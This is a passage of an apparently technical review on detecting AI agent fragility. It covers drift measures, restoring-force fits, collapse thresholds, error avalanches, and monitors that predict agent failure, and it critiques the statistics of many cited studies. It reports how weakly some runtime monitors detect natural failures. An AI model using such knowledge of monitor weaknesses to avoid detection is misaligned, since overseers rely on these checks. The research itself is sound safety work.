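The advice to measure the controller's effort instead of its success may transfer to AI agents better than the statistics do. An agent's effort might show in how often it makes corrections, retries steps and rereads files. If it has to do these things more and more to produce equally good work, it may be becoming fragile. This suggestion is based on an analogy, since the drone experiments did not involve language models.

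Some evidence suggests that an agent's success can hide the effort it took. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) found that successful coding runs differed in how much failed work they contained. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), 71% of successful coding runs had at least one error along the way. Before recovery became impossible, 92% of successful runs responded to at least one sign of an error, compared with 37% of failed runs. An agent may therefore stop correcting errors well before it fails, whereas a damaged drone's controller keeps correcting as it loses control.

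Effort could rise or fall before a failure. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) studied agents with unreliable tools and found both patterns. In 48.6% of the failed runs, the agent kept using tools intensively without recovering, and in 26.7% it gave up early. An alarm that responded only to rising effort would miss the runs where the agent gave up early.

Simple counts of tool calls are also hard to interpret. In *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 tool calls in failed runs and 64 in successful ones, and many of the extra calls were fruitless retries. But *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) points out that agents take longer over harder tasks whether or not they succeed, so a long run may only mean that the task is difficult. Repeated calls can also be normal. *EmailBench* (2026) notes that an agent may call the same tool several times to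 page through results or look up several people.

It would again be fairer to compare recovery from the same kind of error early and late in a run, as long as the comparison also counted errors the agent left uncorrected. An agent that uses up every retry its harness allows might be the closest equivalent to a motor at its limit. The results from hovering drones may also be a reason to make these comparisons during demanding work, because an agent that is becoming fragile might still handle routine steps without visible effort.

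## Context drift that levels off

Dongre and colleagues found that a model's drift from its goal levelled off over a conversation, although it is commonly expected to grow with every turn. They proposed that something pulls a model back when it strays, and they fitted an equation to estimate the strength of this pull. The same equation describes recovery, though they weren't looking for a warning of failure.

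### Distance from a reference model

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Dongre and colleagues compared the probabilities of the model under test with those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that received the original goal and the same conversation. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y))

Here q(y) is the tested model's probability for an output y, p(y) is GPT-4.1's, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. If the two models assign the same probabilities, D is zero. Suppose only two outputs are possible, and the tested model gives each 50% while GPT-4.1 gives them 90% and 10%. Then D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

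This can detect shifts too subtle to show in the text, but it measures distance from GPT-4.1, not from the goal, so a model that pursues the goal in a different style will score badly. GPT-4.1 also reads the tested model's earlier replies and could pick up drift from them, as some models did in the portfolio takeovers. If both models drift in the same direction, D may stay level.

The divergence values are also surprisingly large. A value of 15, typical of one of the tasks, means that the tested model's choices were on average about three million times as likely under its own probabilities as under GPT-4.1's. Such a ratio is hard to believe for single words of ordinary prose. The figure may be a sum over many words, or it may depend mostly on words with almost no probability under GPT-4.1.

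A drift score can be computed without another model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) combines the weighted share of rules an agent is breaking with the difference between its recent mix of actions and the mix in a session that followed the rules.

### Rewriting a passage and playing a customer

In the rewriting task, a model had to rewrite a passage at every turn as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, the user made requests that conflicted with these rules, first for a more conversational style, then for a personal anecdote, and so on. The conversations lasted eight turns, and in one version Dongre and colleagues repeated the rules at turns 3 and 6. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B, all released in 2024.

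The paper includes an example in which Llama 8B exceeds its word limit twice and complies again after a reminder. The example can't be a literal transcript, because a reply labelled as 115 words has only about 20, and one of the bullet points after the reminder reads "Reminder restores concise academic style and structure."

The other experiments used τ-bench, which tests customer service agents in a simulated shop and airline. A language model plays the customer, the agent uses tools to resolve the request, and a program checks the final state of the database (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026). Dongre and colleagues measured drift in the simulated customers, not the agents. One customer was supposed to book an economy flight without giving a date of birth, but gave it anyway. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) reports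 similar failures in small models that played customers.

Without reminders, the customers' average divergence was between 5.8 and 6.9, depending on the model, and stayed in a fairly narrow band. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the averages by 6% to 12%. OpenAI's o1 also scored the replies from 1 to 5, and its average scores rose from 2.7–2.9 without reminders to 3.3–3.4 with them. This suggests that reminders help, but o1 was given GPT-4.1's reply as the ideal answer, so its scores are not an independent check. In some cases the drift resumed after a reminder.

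### Fitting a restoring force

To explain the levelling off, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

ΔD = a + bD + noise

The expected change in D is zero at D = −a/b, the estimated equilibrium. If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is above this level and rise when it is below, so a negative b is interpreted as a restoring force. For Llama 8B without reminders, a was 29.2 and b was −1.432, which gives an equilibrium of 20.4. With reminders, a was 42.9 and b was −2.444, and the equilibrium fell to 17.6.

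The slope also contains a measure of resilience, in the sense of speed of return. Let x be the distance of D from its equilibrium. The fitted line then becomes:

next x = (1 + b) × x + noise

This is the ecologists' equation for recovery, where 1 + b is the fraction of a deviation that remains after each turn. If b is −0.2, 80% remains, and if b is −1, none does.

| | b | Surviving fraction (1 + b) | Estimated equilibrium |
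|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.957 | 0.04 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 with reminders | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.049 | −0.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with reminders | −1.007 | −0.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.432 | −0.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with reminders | −2.444 | −1.44 | 17.6 |

The size of the divergences suggests that these estimates come from the rewriting task. With reminders, the equilibrium rose for Llama 70B, although Dongre and colleagues write that reminders consistently lowered it. The fall for Llama 8B comes from a fit that contradicts the theory. With a surviving fraction of −1.44, a deviation of 1 from 17.6 becomes −1.44, then about 2.1, then −3.0, so the fitted process swings away from 17.6 instead of settling there. This may be because the reminders came only at turns 3 and 6. Divergence may have dropped and then risen again, whereas the fitted line assumes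 the same conditions at every turn.

A restoring force, if one exists, would pull the model back to its usual divergence, which is not necessarily desirable. For Llama 8B, that divergence is far from the reference. A reminder moves the model towards its goal, so a quick return to the usual divergence means that the reminder soon wears off.

### A bound that turns negative

Dongre and colleagues also give a formula for how far divergence can be from its equilibrium D* after t turns:

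|D_t − D*| ≤ λ^t × |D_0 − D*| + (ε − δ) / (1 − λ)

Here λ is the surviving fraction (between 0 and 1), ε is the largest possible noise, and δ is the average strength of the reminders. Suppose λ is 0.5, ε is 1, δ is 2, and the model starts 8 units from equilibrium. After three turns, the bound is 1 − 2 = −1, but a distance can't be negative.

A steady push moves the equilibrium itself, so it is a mistake to treat reminders as shrinking the distance to the old equilibrium. In a linear version of the model used by Dongre and colleagues, the equilibrium falls by δ / (1 − λ), which is 4 in this example, and despite noise, drift eventually stays within ε / (1 − λ) = 2 of the new level. They call their bound illustrative, and it works only as an informal statement that reminders can lower the level.

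In the corrected version, the same push would move the equilibrium by 20 instead of 4 if λ were 0.9. Steady pressure away from the goal would likewise shift a slowly recovering model further. A rising level of drift could therefore indicate slower recovery, if the pressure had not changed.

### Noise that looks like a restoring force

After someone rolls a six, the next roll will probably be lower, although nothing pulls the die back. Likewise, if each turn's divergence is a fixed average plus independent noise, the expected next value is always that average. The expected change is then the average minus the current value, so the slope b is −1. Both Llama 70B slopes are almost exactly −1.

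Medical researchers know this problem well. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013) note in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* that when two unrelated measurements have equal variance, the first value and the change have a correlation of −1/√2, or about −0.71. Early values would then explain half the variance in the changes (R² = 0.5). Dongre and colleagues report nearly the same R², 0.494, for both GPT-4.1 and Llama 70B without reminders. They also cite rank correlations below −0.7 as support for a restoring force, but noise alone produces about −0.7, and two of their six correlations are weaker than that.

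A similar dispute concerns stroke patients, among whom those with the worst impairments seem to improve most. In *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) argue that when the first and later measurements are uncorrelated, researchers should compare the correlation between the first measurement and the change with −0.71 instead of 0. They still found evidence of a real effect beyond this statistical artefact in several sets of patients.

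A control in Dongre and colleagues' results suggests that the slopes reflect measurement noise. When GPT-4.1 is compared with itself under the same goal and history, its divergence should be zero at every turn, so any variation should come from the measurement. Its slope is still −0.957, about the same as Llama 70B's.

Very fast recovery would produce the same pattern as independent noise, so these data can't distinguish between them. Repeated measurements would help. Chiolero and colleagues describe a correction in which k is the share of the variance due to measurement error:

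corrected b = (b + k) / (1 − k)

If b is −0.6 and half the variance is measurement error, the corrected slope is −0.2. The surviving fraction is then 80% rather than 40%, so recovery is much slower than the uncorrected slope suggests. k is easier to estimate in a language model than in a patient, because an experimenter can sample the same turn many times from an identical history.

### What eight turns can show

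Each line was probably fitted to only seven points, which may be averages over several conversations. Eight turns give seven changes from one turn to the next, and each of the six reported rank correlations is a value that seven pairs of numbers can produce. The user's demands followed a script, so differences between turns may mostly show which demands were hardest to resist.

Short series also make recovery look faster than it is. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue, 2020) gives the approximate bias of a common estimator as −(1 + 3φ)/n, where φ is the true surviving fraction and n is the number of observations. If φ is 0.8 and n is 8, the bias is about −0.43, so the average estimate is about 0.37. A deviation that takes three turns to halve would seem to halve in less than one.

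The formula is rough for such short series, but simulations show the same tendency. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, cite a case with six observations in which the usual estimator underestimated a true value of 0.9 by 0.73.

The bias is especially a problem for early warning because it grows as recovery slows. With eight observations, a rise in the true surviving fraction from 0.4 to 0.8 would appear on average as a rise from about 0.13 to 0.37, and individual estimates would typically be off by another 0.2 to 0.3. But bias alone does not explain slopes near −1, since correcting for it raises the surviving fraction for Llama 70B without reminders from −0.05 to only about 0.12. The bigger problem is that seven changes are consistent with a wide range of true values.

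### Longer conversations and newer models

Studies from 2026 found that effects levelled off over longer runs, though they measured something other than divergence from a reference model. In *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged code, comments or meals after 5 to 50 earlier turns with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The skewed history shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and 50 turns had no more effect than five.

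Temkit sees this as consistent with Dongre and colleagues' equilibrium, but another result in the same study casts doubt on a restoring force. Five skewed turns had the same effect wherever they came in a 50-turn conversation. If the models had been recovering, early skewed turns should have mattered less than late ones. The effect was small, so some fading may have gone undetected.

Drift might also level off because a model's earlier answers constrain its later ones. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes models that answered the same question repeatedly with their past answers in the prompt. Their probabilities drifted at first, then became roughly stable as the answers accumulated. Such a model could settle on a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

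*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest runs. Three copies of a model talked to one another for 1,000 rounds without a set topic, using models that included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The meaning of the text moved away from its starting point early on, then largely stopped moving, even though the agents kept using new words. Data from the first 50 rounds partly predicted the final level, with an average error of 0.060 compared with a late average of 0.192. In shorter runs, outside disturbances every 30 rounds did not reliably widen the range of ideas. The state resists disturbance, but few people would want a research agent to be stuck in it. The agents had no goal, so the study can't show whether they would have kept to one.

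The level at which drift settles also depends on which other models are in the conversation. Ko and Geiping (2026) found in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that models debating copies of themselves for 20 turns ended up in distinct regions of an embedding space, which represents texts as points. When different models debated each other, some pulled their partners towards their own region. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily moved.

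Studies of whether models keep to rules are less consistent. *SEQUOR* (2026) reports that accuracy declined over conversations of up to 50 turns, by as much as 12% for a Gemini model in three of the set-ups. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), 88% of Gemini Flash-Lite's five-turn decline under pressure occurred at turn 2, and its performance then levelled off, while GPT-5.4 did not decline. *Agent Drift* (2026) predicts, from a simulation rather than measurements of agents, that drift will accelerate over hundreds of interactions.

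### How a stable agent can still derail

Levelling off doesn't contradict the derailed runs in the vending business, because a stable state can have a limit beyond which the agent no longer returns. A straight-line fit can't reveal such a limit. It assumes that the pull grows in proportion to the deviation, like a bowl whose sides rise forever. Suppose the real rule is:

change in x = −0.5 × x × (1 − x/10)

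The system moves 0.8 back towards equilibrium at x = 2, but 1.2 further away at x = 12. Someone who observed only small deviations would estimate a slope of about −0.5 and would not know that recovery stops at 10.

A single large shock could carry an agent past this point, and so could ordinary noise (*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, 2026). The content of the disturbance may matter too. In a pilot experiment with models that kept extending their own text, *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) found signs that adversarial insertions lowered the barriers between stable states.

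Short tests could easily miss such escapes. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of escaping at each turn, it would escape in fewer than 1% of eight-turn conversations but in about 86% of runs lasting 2,000 turns, the maximum number of messages in the original Vending-Bench. Because the chance would be the same at every turn, the agent's earlier recoveries would give no warning.

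## Sudden collapse in tasks where the true state is known

To find the limit beyond which an agent no longer recovers, a researcher has to know what the agent should believe at every step. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, used puzzles in which a simulator records the true state after each action. They asked whether success declines gradually as the puzzles get harder or drops suddenly at a threshold, as water turns to steam at its boiling point.

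### Sixteen kinds of puzzle

In the main puzzle, an agent moves objects between rooms and containers in a required order. State size is the number of rooms, containers and items it must track. State dependency is the number of conditions linking each subgoal to the current state. To put a key in a box, for example, the agent may only need to know that the box is open, or it may also need to know where the key is and whether it has finished an earlier subgoal.

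The harness calls the model three times per step. In one call, the model reads a written record of the state and chooses an action. In another, it updates the record after seeing the result, and in a third, it checks the action but cannot stop it. Because the record has a fixed structure, Song and Cai could compare it with the simulator's true state at every step.

They tested state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6, in a grid of 16 cells. Each cell had 100 runs of up to 40 steps. Two neighbouring cells counted as a cliff if a statistical test showed, at the 1% level, that the true success rate fell by more than 30 percentage points between them. With 100 runs per cell, a measured drop has to exceed 40 points to meet this criterion.

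Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run at a state size of 5. At 10, its success depended on the number of conditions, and at 20 and 40 it never succeeded. In a finer scan with a dependency of 1, success dropped at a size of about 14. Size and dependency both affected success in a navigation task, and failures began at smaller sizes in a task with chains of tools.

Song and Cai's estimates don't support their claim that stronger models collapse later. The collapse came at about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o, 14 for Haiku 4.5 and 10 for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o mini collapsed last, although it is the small version of GPT-4o and older than Haiku 4.5.

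### What can produce a cliff

According to Song and Cai, gradual error accumulation should produce a smooth decline, so a cliff suggests a limit on how much state the agent can maintain. This holds in the simplest case, where every tracked item adds the same independent chance of a fatal error. Doubling the state then squares the success rate, as in the r^H formula. Squaring lowers success by at most 25 percentage points, from 50% to 25%, which is too little to count as a cliff.

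Small errors can also add up in a way that does produce one. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, assume that a model's processing of each token is slightly off, and that the output goes wrong only when the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task (c), a noise rate (r) and the number of directions in which the answer can go wrong (q). For q = 4, their formula becomes:

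accuracy = 1 − (1 + x) × e^(−x), where x = 2 / (r × c²)

The table applies both ideas to Song and Cai's four state sizes, treating size as length. The noise rate is 0.008, and the rate of independent errors is set to give 50% success at a size of 20.

| State size | Success with independent errors | Success with a threshold for accumulated error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 71% | 71% |
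| 20 | 50% | 13% |
| 40 | 25% | 1% |

The last column would pass the cliff test between sizes 10 and 20, and a larger q makes the fall steeper, although nothing in this model changes abruptly at any size. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including arithmetic and list reversal, with 200,000 prompts to models from Google and DeepSeek. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. Their tasks were single prompts with no environment to act on, so the formula may not describe Song and Cai's agents. It does show that a cliff can have a simpler cause than a collapse.

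Pass-or-fail scoring can also make a gradual change look like a sudden jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about abilities that seem to emerge suddenly in larger models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument, but also reports jumps during training that appear in continuous measures, so the argument doesn't explain every case. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, illustrates the effect. The share of tasks completed fell almost to zero on the longest workflows, while scores that gave credit for partial progress stayed high.

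The choice of puzzle may also exaggerate how common cliffs are. In a pilot study, Song and Cai looked for an environment in which success dropped by at least 20 points between neighbouring levels of dependency, and only the object-moving puzzle met all their criteria. They therefore ran their confirmatory test on a task they already knew had steep drops.

### A cliff between tasks

Even if the cliff reflects a real limit, it separates easier puzzles from harder ones. An agent given a puzzle of size 20 faces that size from its first step, so it never gradually approaches the limit in a way that could slow its recovery. Dai and colleagues also kept their yeast cultures under fixed conditions, but they measured recovery at each dilution factor and found that it slowed near the threshold. Song and Cai did not measure recovery at each state size.

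The simulator would make this fairly easy to measure. An experimenter could run Haiku 4.5 at state sizes of 6, 10 and 13, change one entry in its written record, and count the steps until the record was right again. If correction took longer as the size approached 14, that would be evidence of critical slowing down. To test for a warning within a run, the experimenter could add an item every few steps and repeat the disturbance as the state grew. Some real work may resemble this second test, since a coding agent often has more files and decisions to track as it works.

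### Two steps of warning

Song and Cai also examined whether the agent's record or its actions went wrong first. They counted the state as lost when the record's agreement with the truth, averaged over a short window, fell below 50%. They compared that moment with the first invalid action, one whose conditions did not hold in the true state. The analysis covered two models in three environments, with 61 to 88 failed runs for each combination.

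The agent lost track of the state before its first invalid action in 71% to 78% of these runs. In another 22% to 26%, both happened at the same step, which leaves no time for a warning. The median lead was two steps in every combination. For Haiku 4.5 in the main puzzle, average agreement was 84% three steps before the first invalid action, then fell to 68%, 51% and 39% over the next three steps. The average fell gradually, but it could hide abrupt changes in individual runs, as with the coding agents that broke their rules.

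The order partly results from the design. The agent chooses its actions by reading the record, so invalid actions are less likely while the record is accurate, and many will follow an error in it. The analysis also left out successful runs. If agreement often fell below 50% in those runs too and then recovered, an alarm at that level would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

A human supervisor could do little in two steps. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports a similarly short window in 771 failed runs from another project, 61% of which ended within three steps of going wrong. Software can react faster. When Dubey rolled flagged runs back to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and continued from there, 45% of the failures became successes, compared with 16% in a control that only resampled. A short lead may therefore be enough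 if the harness can pause the agent automatically and the agent's recent actions can be reversed, unlike, for example, an email already sent to a supplier.

### World-state error and avalanches

In a follow-up for a conference in May 2027, *World Model Science* (Song and Cai, 2027), the same researchers looked at how errors develop over a run. They reconstruct the state that the agent's behaviour implies and compare it with the state supported by the benchmark. The comparison can cover up to seven components, such as task progress, beliefs about the environment and the current plan. World-state error is:

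e = √(Σ weight × difference²)

The weights add up to 1, and fidelity is 1 − e. Suppose two components are each weighted 0.5. If the agent is completely right about its progress (a difference of 0) and completely wrong about the stock (a difference of 1), then e = √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and fidelity is 0.29.

An error avalanche is an unbroken series of steps in which e stays above a set threshold. Its size is the sum of the errors in those steps, and its duration is the number of steps. With a threshold of 0.5 and errors of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the avalanche has a size of 2.1 and lasts three steps. An avalanche that ends before the run does is a perturbation followed by a recovery, so its duration is a recovery time, though Song and Cai don't present it as a measure of resilience. They mainly report the distribution of avalanche sizes and how it changes with the task, but they could use the same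 data to test whether avalanches last longer as an agent nears failure.

The local–global gap measures how far an agent can look competent after it has lost track of its task. It is the validity of the current action (1 if valid, 0 if not) minus the agent's fidelity, so a valid action by an agent with a fidelity of 0.3 gives a gap of 0.7. In GAIA, a set of questions that require looking things up, the average gap reached 0.857 where agents drew intermediate conclusions. In customer service for a simulated airline, it was between 0.62 and 0.68.

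The GAIA figure may overstate how wrong the agents were. Song and Cai derived the true state from GAIA's answers, which an agent halfway through its research hasn't found yet. Its picture of the task may differ from the true state because it is incomplete, not because the agent has lost track. The airline benchmark supplies a reference for bookings and rules, so a gap there is easier to interpret.

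### Power laws and simpler explanations

Song and Cai compare these avalanches with those in a sandpile. As grains fall on a pile, it steepens by itself until one more grain may move almost nothing or set off a large slide. Physicists call this self-organised criticality. Slide sizes follow a power law, meaning that frequency falls as a fixed power of size and there is no typical size.

If agents behaved like this kind of sandpile, early warning would be hard. The sandpile stays near its critical state all the time, so there is no gradual approach for a monitor to detect. The evidence for the comparison is weak, as Song and Cai partly acknowledge. In the retail version of τ-bench, the customer service test, a pure power law described the avalanche sizes less well than either a power law with an upper cut-off or a lognormal distribution, which can arise when many random factors multiply.

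An even simpler two-state Markov model also explained part of the pattern. In this model, the agent's picture is either right or wrong, and each state has a fixed chance of lasting another step. If a wrong picture has an 80% chance of persisting, errors come in clusters lasting five steps on average. The chance of recovery stays at 20% throughout, so clustered errors alone are not a sign that the agent is becoming fragile.

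Larger avalanches in longer runs are not strong evidence either. The largest avalanche grew from 7 to 490 as Song and Cai lengthened the puzzle. But if the error at each step is at most 1, an avalanche can't be larger than the number of steps, so short runs can't produce large avalanches, whatever the cause.

In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, agents had an estimated 0.97 chance of leaving an incorrect state, so they did not get stuck in their mistakes. But they also had an estimated 0.82 chance of leaving a successful state. A system like this may have no strong tendency to return to its usual state, and therefore none that could gradually weaken.

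### Injected stress and natural stress

Two of the follow-up's experiments tested whether stress predicts failure. In the puzzle, Song and Cai injected stress at several levels in runs of 64 steps, and the level predicted collapse with an AUROC of 0.979. In the retail task, they injected no stress and measured what arose by itself early in a run, which predicted a wrong final outcome with an AUROC of only 0.616.

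If stress scores in successful and failed runs followed bell curves of equal width, an alarm that went off in 5% of successful runs would catch about 89% of failures at an AUROC of 0.979 and about 11% at 0.616.

Collapse was easier to predict in the puzzle because the experimenters varied the stress widely in a task they controlled. The result is useful evidence that stress causes collapse. But a monitor has to infer a deployed agent's stress from its behaviour, in tasks that also differ in many other ways. The retail result is closer to that situation and is therefore better evidence about early warning.

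Dubey found a similar contrast. Monitors trained on healthy runs caught many faults injected into agents, such as loops and series of tool errors. On a small set of natural failures, their AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, so they tended to score healthy runs as more suspicious than failed ones.

### A bad run or a hard task

The run itself may have given the retail monitor less information than even its score of 0.616 suggests. Song and Cai report in an appendix that task difficulty predicted failure about as well, and that adding early stress to difficulty improved the prediction only slightly.

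*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses two coding tasks to illustrate the problem. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the harder task a higher risk has an AUROC of 0.9 across all 20 runs. Its AUROC within either task is 0.5, because it gives every attempt at the same task the same risk.

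In larger collections, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind an AUROC paired runs that differed in task or model. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore compared only runs in which the same model attempted the same task. Monitors mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in those runs. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the agent's failure rate on its other attempts at a task alone gave a median AUROC of 0.855. By comparison, 0.616 is even less impressive, although the two figures come from different data.

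The signal grew stronger later in some runs. In one collection of coding runs by older Llama models, its AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The signal tended to be weaker in more capable models. Among 17 models, the AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. Success with an older agent may therefore be poor evidence that the signal will work on newer ones.

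How good a signal has to be depends on what people do with it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs to find out when it is worth abandoning a suspicious run and spending the saved computation on other tasks. In their main test, the signal needed an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 within tasks to make this worthwhile. A less drastic response, such as rereading a file, might be worthwhile at a lower AUROC.

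Access to a model's internal activations may help predict failure, but the evidence is mixed. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used those of small models and reached 0.81 and 0.86 after the first round in two tests. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried activations from two larger models and found almost no early signal within tasks. They suggest that such early predictions may partly reflect task difficulty.

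An agent's own confidence also predicts the outcome poorly early in a run. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five models for a confidence score at every step of long research tasks. The score's average AUROC was about 0.60 halfway through and reached 0.85 only at the end. In a separate test on command-line tasks, the halfway AUROC for three of the models was 0.66 to 0.78. Li and colleagues think the difference arises because an agent doing research can abandon an unpromising search without consequences, whereas a command may change files that later steps depend on. All these figures compare runs across different tasks, so they may again partly reflect task difficulty. A live monitor also couldn't identify the halfway point of a run.

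### Work without an answer key

Measuring world-state error requires knowing the true state, which is seldom known in real work. *OSWorld 2.0* shows how much effort it takes to supply even part of it. The benchmark has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its developers built their own versions of 31 websites, wrote an average of 27 checkpoints per task and had two people independently complete each task to check the scoring. The resulting score covers only the final state, while Song and Cai's error measure needs a reference at every step.

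The benchmark suggests that the local–global gap exists outside puzzles. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, completed 20.6% of the tasks. The agents generally handled individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their budget finding and repairing their own mistakes.

A monitor may not need the whole state. Mittal recommends checking individual steps wherever a simple consistency test is available, because a monitor that checks only final success detects errors after they have done damage. For a vending agent, software could compare the stock listed in its notes with the contents of the storage. Dubey used a similar check, which recalculated an agent's reported totals from the tool results it had received. The check caught 60% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. Such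 a check detects errors only after they occur. But if the harness ran the check repeatedly, it could also record how long each error lasted, which is the recovery time a resilience test needs.

### Can an abrupt collapse be silent?

A sudden collapse might give no warning even to a monitor that knew the true state. Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, make this argument about systems that reinforce their own most common choices. Suppose a system picks among N options, and P(s) is the probability of option s. At each round the probabilities change as follows:

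next P(s) = (1 − β) × P(s)^α / Σ P^α + β/N

The sum covers all the options. The exponent α sets the strength of the feedback. If α is 2 and β is negligible, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. β is the share of probability spread evenly across the options to add novelty. An even spread is stable while α is below 1 / (1 − β). Above that threshold, one option takes over. With 50 options and β = 0.003, entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, drops at once to about 30% of its maximum when α crosses the threshold.

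Physicists call such a jump a first-order transition. Truong and Truong contrast it with continuous transitions, in which the new state grows gradually from the old one. They argue that critical slowing down is a feature of continuous transitions, and that in their model recovery time and variance stay finite until the jump, so no warning is possible.

Their own equations contradict this. At each round, a small deviation from the even spread is multiplied by (1 − β) × α. This factor is the surviving fraction in the ecologists' recovery equation, and it reaches 1 at the threshold. With β = 0.003, the half-life of a small disturbance is about one round at α = 0.5, six rounds at α = 0.9 and 230 rounds at α = 1. Recovery therefore slows without limit before the jump. The same slowing precedes the jump at a fold, so an abrupt collapse can still give advance warning.

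Still, when the even and the collapsed state are both stable, a large enough random push can cause a collapse before recovery has slowed completely. In Truong and Truong's experiments with a small neural network, both states were stable when α was between 97% and 100% of its threshold. At 97%, the half-life would already be about 23 rounds, so a monitor would have had some slowing to measure. If both states were stable over a much wider range, a collapse could come while recovery was still fast.

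Truong and Truong's model doesn't apply directly to Song and Cai's agents. For AI, they derive it for a language model that developers repeatedly retrain on its own output, so its weights change each round, whereas an agent's weights stay fixed during a run. The failures also differ, since the retrained model has lost variety in its output, while the puzzle agent has an inaccurate record of where things are. Their argument is therefore no reason to rule out slower recovery as a warning sign for agents. The puzzles can't settle the question either, because in the main grid Song and Cai fixed each puzzle's difficulty in advance and never brought a running agent gradually to the point of collapse.

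## Testing whether agents recover from injected faults

To measure recovery directly, an experimenter has to disturb an agent on purpose and watch what it does next. Two research teams have done this, one by breaking the tools of single agents and the other by destroying resources that a group of agents shared. Neither team checked whether an agent recovers more slowly late in a run than early on, but an experimenter might adapt their methods to test this.

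### Obvious and deceptive tool faults

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 400 tasks in a simulated world of 270 tools. An agent might have to look up a share price, convert it to euros and email the result. The tasks had four structures, with 100 tasks each. In the simplest, the tools formed a single chain without substitutes. In the second, one step had a direct substitute, such as another weather service. In the third, the substitute was a different series of tools, and the fourth combined several such choices in a longer task. The shortest solution to each task took 5 to 15 tool calls, and a run could last at most 25 steps.

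Each model attempted every task without faults and then with four kinds of fault. An obvious fault produced an error message, while a deceptive one returned false data in the normal format. Temporary faults affected only the first call to a tool, and permanent ones affected every call.

| Fault | Example | Correct response | Average recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, temporary | "Service unavailable", once | Try again | 81% |
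| Obvious, permanent | "Tool not found", every time | Take another route, or stop if there is none | 38% |
| Deceptive, temporary | Tokyo's weather instead of Beijing's, once | Notice and try again | 28% |
| Deceptive, permanent | Tokyo's weather instead of Beijing's, every time | Notice, then take another route or stop | 18% |

These averages cover all nine models, with a prompt warning that tools might fail. Even the deceptive faults, such as a negative price or a confirmed booking without a booking number, were meant to be detectable by common sense. Agents would probably do worse with a plausible error, such as a stock count of 40 instead of 4.

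The recovery rate is the share of runs with a fault in which the agent responded correctly, whether or not it went on to finish the task. Zhu and colleagues also measured how efficiently agents recovered:

recovery cost = 1 − (fewest calls needed) / (calls made)

Both counts cover calls from the faulty response to the end of the task. An agent that needs at least four more calls but makes eight has a cost of 0.5. The cost is 1 if the agent fails the task.

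The published average costs count runs that never reached the fault as zero, which makes some weak models look better than they are. In the simplest tasks with deceptive permanent faults and without the warning, Qwen3.5-397B had a lower cost than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.79 compared with 0.92), although it recovered less often (7.5% compared with 12.6%). These recovery rates imply that only 80 of Qwen's 100 runs reached the fault, and 95 of Claude's. If only those runs were counted, Qwen's cost would be 0.99 and Claude's 0.97.

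### The effect of a warning

The warning told agents to check whether returned values made sense, and to stop and report the problem if no tool could do a required step. It raised Sonnet 4.6's recovery rate from 60% to 91% for obvious temporary faults, and from 5% to 30% for deceptive temporary faults. For deceptive temporary faults, the recovery rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, rose from 8% to 55%.

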